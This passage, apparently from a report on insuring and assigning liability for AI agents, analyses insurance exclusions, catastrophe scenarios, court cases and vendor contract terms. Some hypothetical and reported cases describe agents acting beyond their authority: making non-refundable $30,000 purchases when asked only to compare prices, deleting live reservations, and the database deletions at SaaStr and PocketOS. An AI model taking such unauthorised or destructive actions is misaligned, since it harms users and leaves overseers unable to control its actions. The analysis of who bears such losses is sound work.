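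A lower limit that applies only to failures of a model provider is more precise. If the insurer in the earlier example pays at most $10,000 per policy for such a failure, its bill for 1,000 policies falls from $50 million to $10 million, and the standard deviation per policy falls from $4,925 to about $945. Each customer bears the other $40,000. Leung and colleagues expect such limits, or outright exclusions, to be among the market's first responses.

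An exclusion for upstream model failure completely removes the insurer's exposure to such failures, provided the insurer can prove the model was at fault. It also removes much of the coverage customers need. In the example, the insurer would still cover ordinary losses of $500 a year per policy, but customers would bear about half of the total expected loss of $995, including the entire loss from the disaster.

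The wording of the exclusion also affects which claims it defeats. Trout and colleagues describe an exclusion for large-scale outages at model providers, but elsewhere their examples of upstream failure include "hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. An exclusion that covers hallucinations could defeat a claim by a single shop whose agent invented a refund rule, even though no other policyholder suffered a loss. An insurer that wants to avoid accumulation has no reason to exclude that claim. It could limit the exclusion to faults that affect many of the provider's customers within a stated period.

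### Catastrophe scenarios

An insurer can work through an imagined disaster in detail to decide how much cover it can safely sell. Suppose it has 1,000 policies, and 550 of the customers use the same provider. A faulty update makes agents pay some invoices twice. Of the 550 customers, 220 let their agents make payments, and each loses $10,000 an hour until the provider withdraws the update.

If the provider takes five hours to discover the problem, the insurer owes $11 million. If it takes two days, the losses reach $105.6 million, although a $250,000 limit on each policy would reduce the insurer's bill to $55 million. These figures are invented, but they show that the time to discovery matters more than almost anything else the insurer could ask about. The insurer might therefore require an automatic stop when payments exceed a daily total.

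Trout and colleagues want risk-modelling firms and regulators to develop shared scenarios, as Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done for cyberattacks. Each scenario should include a definition of the event, estimates of the largest probable loss and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years, and the share of the insurer's capital that the event would use up. They suggest that the US Federal Insurance Office could help at little cost, because it already asks insurers to model a terrorist attack each year and could choose one that involves AI.

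Scenarios for model failures will be less reliable than those for storms. Leung and colleagues point out that a hurricane has an outside cause and a measurable strength, while a model failure has no obvious scale of severity. An insurer can list the policyholders that depend on a model, but it has to guess what share of them a fault would affect.

### One event or a thousand

Many policies contain an aggregation clause, which defines when several losses count as one. This determines how many deductibles the policyholder pays and which limits apply. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the 2001 attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

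Suppose an application developer releases a faulty update to its refund agent. The agent makes wrong payments at 1,000 client firms, and each firm claims $20,000 from the developer. The total is $20 million. The developer's policy pays up to $5 million per event and $15 million per year, with a deductible on each event. What the insurer pays depends on the count:

| Deductible per event | Insurer pays if the update is one event | Insurer pays if there are 1,000 events |
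|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5 million | $10 million |
| $25,000 | $5 million | Nothing |

The developer wants a court to find 1,000 events if the policy has the lower deductible, but a single event if it has the higher one, because no separate claim would exceed the higher deductible. Neither side can tell from the clause alone which reading will favour it.

The number of events also matters when the claims fall under 1,000 different policies. Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 firms and pays each of them $20,000. Its reinsurance pays up to $15 million of any event above the first $5 million. If the update counts as one event, the reinsurer pays $15 million and the insurer pays $5 million. If it counts as 1,000 events, each loss is below $5 million, so the insurer pays the whole $20 million. If the insurer's policies and its reinsurance contract define an event differently, it could owe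 policyholders more and also recover less from the reinsurer.

When deciding whether several losses count as one, courts have often looked at whether they happened close together in time and place. This test works for a fire but poorly for software, because one update can reach firms on several continents and its effects may appear over months. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should name the common factor, for instance by specifying whether similar false statements caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

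The number of events can depend on which factor a clause uses. Suppose the developer withdraws the update on Wednesday and on Friday releases a supposedly corrected version that still has the same fault. There are two events if the clause counts releases, but only one if it counts faults. Counting faults fits the technical cause better, but someone must establish that the two failures were the same. Counting releases is easier to check because the developer's records show the release dates.

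### Proposals for losses beyond private capacity

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars from an AI catastrophe, though with difficulty. For larger losses, they discuss other sources of money, each with a different weakness.

One proposal is for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It would follow the example of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which US nuclear operators own. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to check the others' safety and to fund research that no member would pay for alone. They also understand the technology better than an outside insurer does.

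But an AI mutual would have very few members. If three developers of equal size share losses equally and one causes a $9 billion loss, each pays $3 billion, which is far less protection than a pool of 100 firms would give. A weakness shared by all three companies' models could exhaust the mutual's funds just when every member needed them. The mutual would also cover only what the developers owe, so a shop whose supplier was not legally liable would get nothing. Leung and colleagues see more promise in pools for groups of similar firms that use AI, with reinsurance for the largest losses.

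Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the insurance industry, who put it into a trust and receive high interest. If a defined disaster occurs, the insurer takes some or all of the money to pay claims. The cover is expensive, but the full amount is in the trust from the start, so the insurer does not depend on anyone's ability to pay later. Trout and colleagues say these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

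Nobody has agreed on what should trigger payment from a bond covering AI losses. A bond might pay if a major provider's service is down for 12 hours. It would pay nothing for an update that caused $1 billion of wrong payments while the service stayed up. It might also pay in full for an outage that cost little because most firms switched to a backup. A trigger based on claims would avoid this mismatch, but investors would then depend on claims records that don't yet exist. Some scholars hope the price of such bonds would reveal how dangerous investors think AI is. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because AI companies know much more about their models than investors do.

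A third proposal copies the layered cover of the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest, which would be about $6.5 billion in a $20 billion accident. Trout and colleagues argue that this gave insurers the confidence to enter the market and cover more of the risk than they otherwise would have.

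The middle layer would be harder to build for AI. The $13 billion comes to $130 million each when divided among 100 reactors, but more than $4 billion each among three model providers. The providers might be able to afford it, since Menlo's figures imply that businesses now spend about $122 billion a year with the three companies. But a serious accident could also make customers stop buying AI, and the companies would have to find the money just as their income fell. An AI scheme could spread this layer more widely by including cloud companies and large deployers, though it would have to settle how much each should contribute.

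### The argument over state backing

The main objection to a government layer is moral hazard. Suppose developers and their insurers pay the first $13.5 billion of any disaster, and the government pays the rest. A safety measure costs $50 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It saves society $100 million a year on average, so it is worth having. But it saves the developers and insurers only $13.5 million a year, which is less than it costs, so they have no financial reason to adopt it.

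Experience with terrorism insurance supports the objection. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until the US government stepped in. The government later created a federal backstop. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has generated moral hazard. Leung and colleagues rate state backing highest for moral hazard among the six arrangements they compare, and say it would need deductibles and rules against free riding.

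Defenders reply that the government already bears this risk. It could not credibly promise to let hospitals, banks or power companies collapse after an AI disaster, so developers can already expect some public help. Bankruptcy also weakens developers' incentive to prevent disasters. A developer with $30 billion in assets can't pay for a $100 billion disaster, so even without a state scheme, the safety measure saves it only about $30 million a year, still less than the $50 million cost. If the government agrees in advance to pay, it can at least demand premiums, safety measures and information in return.

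The reply is convincing about the starting point but less so about the remedy. In the example, state backing reduces the developer's benefit from $30 million to $13.5 million, which weakens an already weak incentive. The government could correct this by charging a premium and reducing it by $86.5 million for developers that adopt the measure. To set that discount, it would have to know how much the measure reduces the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net profit, but this does not show that the charges were high enough, because an insurer of rare disasters makes money until one happens. A government that can't calculate the right premium could instead make particular safety measures a condition of its backing. It would then need to know that a measure helps, but not exactly how much.

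## Who is legally liable when an agent causes harm

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes, so the policy's limits and exclusions matter only once somebody has a valid claim. Li notes that no jurisdiction treats an AI agent as a legal person. Nobody can sue an agent, and it has no money of its own to pay damages. A claimant has to bring the claim against the user, the deployer or one of the developers, and what the claimant must prove depends on the legal basis of the claim.

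### Four legal routes

| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant must prove | Where autonomy makes proof hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone whose carelessness contributed | A duty of care, a failure to meet it, and a foreseeable loss that followed | Which human decision was careless? |
| Product liability | Developers and sellers | A defect that caused the harm | One bad act may not show a defect if the agent usually acts correctly |
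| Liability for employees and legal agents | The employer, or the firm that delegated the work | A wrong by the employee or legal agent in the course of the work | Software cannot commit a legal wrong |
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A binding promise, a breach and a loss | Does the agent's act count as the act of the person using it? |

Suppose the shop's agent changes the address on the wrong account and a $900 order goes to a stranger. In negligence, the customer must show that the shop did something a reasonable business would not have, such as letting the agent change addresses without a confirmation email. The shop may reply that it tested the agent and could not have foreseen this mistake. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so this defense weakens as more incidents become public. Causation is harder to prove because the shop or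 its supplier holds the trace, and rerunning the request may produce a different result.

Under the economic loss rule, many US courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, unless the parties had a special relationship or the defendant gave careless information. The rule especially protects agent developers, because they often have no direct dealings with the person who loses money.

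Under product liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove a defect. A software defect is usually a bad design or a missing warning, and many US courts want evidence that a safer design was feasible. A claimant could easily propose a confirmation step before each address change, but proposing a better way to train the model would take expert evidence that few customers could afford for a $900 order.

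US courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed after a teenager's death, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the question. The economic loss rule also blocks most product liability claims for purely financial losses.

The word "agent" is confusing in the third route because in law it means a person or company that agrees to act for someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, classifies a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An employer has to pay for a clerk's careless mistake at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. When an AI agent makes the same mistake, the customer has to show that the shop itself was careless. Under a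 strict reading of these rules, a shop would become harder to sue once it replaced its clerks with software.

The customer's simplest claim is for breach of contract. The shop promised to deliver the order and did not, and the customer usually does not have to explain why the shop failed.

Contracts that agents make are less straightforward. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that the software's act must be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The two laws date from 1999 and 2000, and neither settles what happens when a program goes against its user's instructions.

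Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software, and they ruled against the exchange. That approach suits a program with fixed rules but works less well for an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote a rule that produced the agent's decision.

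### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider requests after travel.

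Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day, bought one back on November 16, and applied for the reduction on November 17. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed C$880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the correct rule was on its website and that its contract terms protected it.

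In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) rejected all three of the airline's arguments. He wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Customers had no reason to trust one part of it more than another. The airline had also failed to supply a copy of the terms it relied on.

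Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, but Rivers still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In a case like this, a claimant can win against a deployer without explaining what went wrong inside the software.

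The award was C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. It appears to be C$10 too low, because the two fares in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 but the calculation of damages starts from C$1,630.36.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind other courts. Sookman (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024) calls it an incremental step from older rulings on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. An airline that submitted its contract terms as evidence might have done better. Moffatt sued only the airline that deployed the chatbot, so the tribunal had no reason to consider the liability of whoever supplied it. The tribunal's main argument, that a chatbot is part of the company's website, does not obviously cover an agent that acts on other companies'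 websites.

### Hiring software and the legal meaning of "agent"

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether an application developer can be liable for work its customers would otherwise do themselves. Workday sells software that helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability, and that companies using it rejected him for more than 100 positions. The software matches, ranks and surfaces candidates, so on its own it is not an AI agent.

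The main US employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces the plaintiffs' case against Workday to those definitions. In July 2024 the court rejected their argument that Workday was an employment agency. It accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, because those customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The agent was Workday, a company, and a company can be an agent in law, although Li describes the ruling as treating the AI system as the employer's agent.

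The case has moved slowly since then:

- On May 16, 2025, the court conditionally certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 or over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Mobley had only a low bar to meet.
- On March 6, 2026, it ruled that job applicants can sue over practices that disadvantage older people even if nobody intended it. HR Dive (2026) reports that it also dismissed some California claims and one disability claim, but let the plaintiffs try again.
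- In June, after they had amended their complaint, Workday lost its attempt to escape the California claims (*Claims Journal's Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools (2026)*).
- On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider classes that could include millions. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

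No court has found that Workday discriminated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The company argues that each employer switches on and configures the tools, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that most of the 15,000 people have no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

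The argument about recruiters depends on people making the final decision, so it would be much harder for a developer to use if its agent rejected applicants by itself. Although an agent's autonomy makes carelessness difficult to prove, in this case it could make the developer easier to hold liable.

### Agents that shop

The most important US ruling on AI agents so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can enter a user's Amazon account and buy things when the user asks. Amazon sued, alleging that the assistant did this against Amazon's terms and without identifying itself as an AI agent (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The court followed an older case about Facebook and held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as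 well as the user's (IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on August 4. The main statute at issue, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing computers without authorisation. The judges said the assistant "is a tool, not a person", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

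The decision concerned a preliminary order, and the lawsuit continues. The judges limited their holding to the meaning of "access" and said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for its assistant's acts in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the access question as new to the courts.

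The ruling helps Perplexity but could put users at legal risk. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms or places orders there. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate users through those terms. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, adds that a developer may become the responsible party if it helps its software enough; nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

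The database deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS do not appear to have led to any judgment, so courts have even less precedent for cases where an agent destroys something than for cases where it buys something.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026 (corrected from December 9 in the original text). It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use online (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). The directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer (DataGuidance, *EU*, 2024).

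A company that puts its own name on somebody else's agent can also count as the manufacturer. So can a deployer that substantially modifies an agent outside the original developer's control and then puts it into service. A model provider is liable as a component manufacturer if its model made the finished product defective. If several companies are liable, the victim can demand the full amount from any of them.

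The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so one bad choice does not automatically make an agent defective. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it.

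Proof is where the directive changes most for agents. Suppose an agent that runs a home's heating turns it off during a January freeze, and an elderly resident falls seriously ill. The resident can't explain why the model did this. The directive allows for that in several steps:

1. The resident presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include traces and test results, with protection for trade secrets.
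2. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court does the same if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the illness.
3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the resident need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.

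The developer can rebut each presumption. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak for prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly for years. If a planted instruction made a defective agent turn off the heating, the attacker's part would not reduce what the developer owes the resident. The developer is still liable if the defect arrived in a later update, as long as it controlled the update. It can't exclude its liability to the resident by contract.

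Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to compensation generally ends after ten years. An insurer that covers developers on occurrence policies could therefore face claims about agents retired long before.

The directive leaves out most of the financial losses in the earlier examples:

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
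|---|---|
| A warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm | Yes, including lost wages |
| An agent destroys a family's photographs | Yes, if the family can't restore them free of charge |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No, because only people can claim, and data used for work do not count |
| An agent sends a user's savings to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
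| An agent unfairly rejects a job applicant | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

The rules also don't cover free, open-source software if its makers develop and supply it without any commercial activity. If a free, open-source agent such as OpenClaw harms someone, there might be no developer who is liable under these rules.

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by December 9, and many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reported on December 1 that Germany's new rules would cover apps and AI systems from December 9. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4, according to Januschewsky's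 *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Under EU law, a person normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

EU countries are adopting the new Product Liability Directive in slightly different ways. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not let defendants argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will. Finland and Sweden may also make it easier for victims to use the presumption for technically complex cases. An insurer covering one agent across the EU will need more than one estimate of the agent's legal risk.

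The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It could have covered financial losses and discrimination where national law allows such claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October over whether to revive such rules.

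### California, Congress and the UK

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies equally to model providers, application developers, deployers and users.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an agent acted by itself, but it does not create a new right to compensation. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their conduct did not cause it, or that someone else was at fault. If the shop's agent sends an order to a stranger, the shop can't answer that the agent decided this by itself, but it can still argue that it tested the agent carefully. As *Moffatt* suggests, the banned argument was probably weak anyway, so AB 316 may matter most in settlement talks, where defendants will have one less point to bargain over.

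No general federal law sets out who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Two Senate bills from 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue the developers of AI systems under federal product liability rules. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the developers' AI tools, provided the developers publish certain information about those tools. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

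In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 governs defective products, but lawyers generally think it does not cover software that customers download or use online. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing the act in 2025. Northern Ireland, however, has to adopt the EU directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes.

### An unwanted $30,000 trip

Suppose a user asks a travel company's AI agent to find a week-long trip to Portugal for six people. The user only wants to compare prices, but the agent buys $18,000 of flights and $12,000 of hotel rooms, all non-refundable, with a card saved in the app. The travel company is the deployer. It bought the agent from an application developer, which built it on a model provider's language model.

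The user bears the loss first because the card has been charged. Under US law, a court may well hold the user to both bookings, since the airline and the hotel received valid names and payment details and had no reason to suspect a mistake. The user's best argument is that a request to search does not authorise a purchase, so the exact wording of the request matters. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people undo some of their own errors when they deal with another party's software, but here the agent made the error.

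Federal law limits a cardholder's liability to $50 when another person uses a credit card without authority. A user might invoke this limit for an AI agent's purchases, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning could defeat the claim, because if the agent is only the user's tool, no other person used the card. Courts have not settled the point. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

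The loss would be smaller if the user noticed quickly. For tickets bought from an airline at least a week before departure, US rules require the airline to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours. If this airline offers cancellation, the loss falls to $12,000 if the user notices the next morning, but is the full $30,000 if they notice a week later.

The user's strongest claim is against the travel company. The company, unlike its software, can legally be the user's agent, and an agent that spends a customer's money without authority normally has to compensate the customer. The user can also sue for breach of contract, subject to any exclusions in the company's terms. If the software described the rooms as refundable, the user could also claim, as Moffatt did, that the company gave careless information. In California, the company could not defend itself by arguing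 that the AI acted autonomously. In any case, the company would have a good defence if the user had written "book the best option".

The user has no contract with the application developer or the model provider, and in most states the economic loss rule would block a claim against either for lost money. If the user instead subscribes to the agent directly from its developer, that developer has a contract with the user and can face much the same claims as the travel company.

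The user cannot claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, even if the agent was plainly defective, because the loss is purely financial. The EU's usual 14-day right to cancel online purchases does not cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates.

The older Package Travel Directive of 2015 is more useful. It makes a company that agrees to arrange a package, such as flights and a hotel for the same trip, liable for booking errors unless the traveller caused them. The travel company could therefore owe the whole $30,000. If the agent had bought only the flights, the user would have to rely on national contract law. Claims against the developers would also depend on national law, and French law is generally more open than German law to claims for purely financial loss.

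| Party | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| User | Up to $30,000, less any cancellation refund | Up to $30,000 if the user caused the error or nobody else is liable |
| Travel company (deployer) | Up to $30,000 if it exceeded its authority or broke its contract | Up to $30,000 for a package; otherwise depends on national contract law |
| Application developer | Probably nothing to the user, unless it sold the agent to the user directly | Nothing under the new directive; possibly something under national law |
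| Model provider | Probably nothing to the user | Nothing under the new directive; a national claim is unlikely |

The travel company may then try to recover its payment from the developers, but whether it can depends on its contracts with them. For its insurer, the most useful safeguard is a screen that shows the $30,000 total and asks the user to confirm it. The company has a strong defence in both the US and Europe if the user confirmed the total, but it will probably have to pay if the agent could buy without that step.

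## How contracts and evidence decide who finally pays

Once a deployer's insurer has compensated the injured party, it can try to recover the money from the application developer or the model provider through subrogation. How much it recovers depends on the contracts those companies signed before the loss and on the evidence that remains afterward.

### The insurer's right to recover

HeplerBroom's *Cyber Insurance Subrogation Claims* reports that insurers are using subrogation more aggressively as cyber losses grow. But an insurer takes over only the rights that its policyholder had. If a deployer agreed to claim no more than $50,000 from its supplier, the deployer's insurer can't claim more either.

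Four kinds of contract clause matter most:

- An indemnity is a promise to pay what the other party comes to owe a third party, usually including its legal costs.
- A liability cap is the most one party can owe the other.
- An exclusion of indirect or consequential loss rules out whole types of damage, such as lost profits, however high the cap is.
- A waiver of subrogation gives up the insurer's right to recover before any loss has happened.

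In *Axis v. Barracuda* (Claims Journal, 2026), Zoll Medical bought email services from Fusion, which used archiving technology from Barracuda Networks. A breach at Barracuda exposed health information about Zoll's customers, who sued Zoll. Zoll settled and then claimed against both suppliers, and Fusion also claimed against Barracuda. Zoll and Fusion later transferred their claims against Barracuda to Fusion's insurer, Axis.

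Zoll had no contract with Barracuda, so for Zoll's claim Axis relied on equitable indemnification, a rule that can make the party at fault reimburse someone who had to pay for its mistake. The insurer of an AI agent's deployer would be in a similar position if it sought reimbursement from a model provider that had dealt only with the application developer.

### What the published terms promise

The table compares the standard business terms of two model providers, Anthropic and OpenAI, with those of two agent vendors, Sierra (customer service agents) and Cognition (software-writing agents). It draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, Sierra's *Platform Services Agreement* (2026) and Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026). OpenAI has since updated its agreement, but ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*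 (2026) shows the same exceptions to the liability cap in the version dated January 1, 2026.

| Company | Claims it will pay for the customer | Cap on what it owes the customer | Main exceptions to the cap | Lost data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Infringement of intellectual property | 12 months' fees | Indemnities | Excluded by name |
| OpenAI | Infringement of intellectual property | 12 months' fees | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Excluded if the loss is indirect |
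| Sierra | Infringement by its platform, but not by the agent's output | 12 months' fees, or 24 for some security incidents | Indemnities | Excluded by name |
| Cognition | Infringement of patents, copyrights or trade secrets | 12 months' fees, or 24 for indemnities and data breaches | Gross negligence, fraud, wilful misconduct | Excluded by name; customers must keep backups |

None of these indemnities covers a deleted database, a wrong payment or an unauthorised promise to a customer. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* argues that when deployers' insurance has gaps, a vendor's indemnity is often their only source of recovery. Under these four sets of terms, a deployer with no insurance for such losses would usually have no indemnity for them either.

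Anthropic and OpenAI also provide their services "as is", although OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation. Anthropic's cap on liability has no exception for gross negligence. But its terms apply only as far as the law permits, and California law, which governs them for US customers, does not let a company contract out of liability for fraud or wilful injury.

Some newer terms deal with agents directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising them appropriately. Sierra's *Horizon Service-Specific Terms* (2026) cover agents that contact people on a business's behalf, and actions in line with the customer's configuration are "deemed authorized by Customer". The clause does not cover actions outside the configuration, so a dispute could depend on what the configuration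 allowed.

Other companies go further. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes terms from the bank Chase that hold a customer responsible for an agent's errors even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". It also quotes the software company Docker, which disclaims liability for an agent's actions whether or not they were authorised or foreseeable.

Indemnities can also shift losses from an AI company to its customers. OpenAI's customers must indemnify it against claims about the applications they build, and the liability cap does not apply to that indemnity. If an injured business won $2 million from OpenAI over such an application, the developer might have to reimburse all of it. But if a fault in the model cost the developer $2 million, the developer could normally recover no more than a year's fees from OpenAI.

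Developers have a reasonable argument for a cap on their liability. A supplier that charges $50,000 a year and faces a 1% annual chance of a $2 million claim would have to set aside $20,000, or 40% of its revenue from that customer, for the expected loss alone. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) warns that making a vendor answer for every consequence turns it into an insurer of decisions it can't control, but that a blanket disclaimer can leave customers with risks that only the vendor controlled.

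Large customers may negotiate better terms than the published ones. Sierra's agreement, for example, lets a signed order form override its standard clauses. A small shop is more likely to accept the published terms.

### A $2 million loss and a $50,000 cap

Suppose a company that runs an online booking system pays an application developer $50,000 a year for an agent. The agent deletes the reservations of several hotels, which claim $2 million from the company. The company's technology E&O policy has a $25,000 deductible, so its insurer pays $1,975,000.

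If the developer's contract caps its liability at 12 months' fees, the insurer can recover at most $50,000, or 2.5% of the loss. It may have to share that with its policyholder, because many US states require the policyholder to be fully compensated first unless the policy provides otherwise. The booking company would then get $25,000 for its deductible, leaving the insurer with $25,000.

The insurer may recover nothing. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) points out that contracts typically classify losses such as a deleted database as indirect and exclude them. A waiver of subrogation would also end the insurer's claim.

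If the contract lifts the cap for gross negligence, as Cognition's does, the insurer could try to prove that the developer was extremely careless, perhaps because it knew about the fault and ignored it. If lawyers and experts cost $150,000, trying to recover the full $2 million is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 7.5%. An ordinary capped claim would cost three times the most it could recover.

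The insurer could instead sue the model provider. The provider's liability cap does not normally bind the booking company, which never agreed to it. But the economic loss rule may block a negligence claim, and many courts allow equitable indemnification only for a party that was not at fault. A booking company that let an agent delete live reservations would struggle to show that it was not at fault.

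The developer could also claim its own loss from the provider. If it pays the provider $3 million a year to serve all its customers, its claim is capped at $3 million, which is more than the whole loss from the deletion. But the developer can claim only the $50,000 it has lost. The low cap in the first contract leaves the rest of the loss with the booking company's insurer, which should therefore set its premium as if it will recover almost nothing.

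### Finding the cause

Even a capped claim requires proof of what went wrong. In the booking company's case, an investigator would consider at least five explanations:

- The model was at fault if it received clear instructions and correct data but chose the wrong action.
- The instructions were at fault if they did not make clear which records to delete. Dated copies show whether the developer or the booking company wrote them.
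- The permissions were excessive if the task did not require access to live reservations. The access settings on the day of the loss would show this.
- The data were bad if a tool gave the agent a list that wrongly marked live reservations as duplicates.
- A user made an error if an employee selected the wrong hotel or approved the deletion without reading it.

The investigator starts with the trace, then checks version records to see which model, instructions and settings were in use. Trout and colleagues also suggest rerunning the prompts on the bare model, without the application developer's scaffolding, to find out whether the fault came from the model or from the product around it. The same method can test other explanations if the investigator changes one thing at a time. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

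| Change from the original setup | Runs with wrong deletions, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Remove the developer's scaffolding | 57 |
| Correct the list of duplicates | 62 |
| State exactly which records to delete | 3 |
| Use another provider's model | 55 |
| Block deletion of live reservations | 0 |

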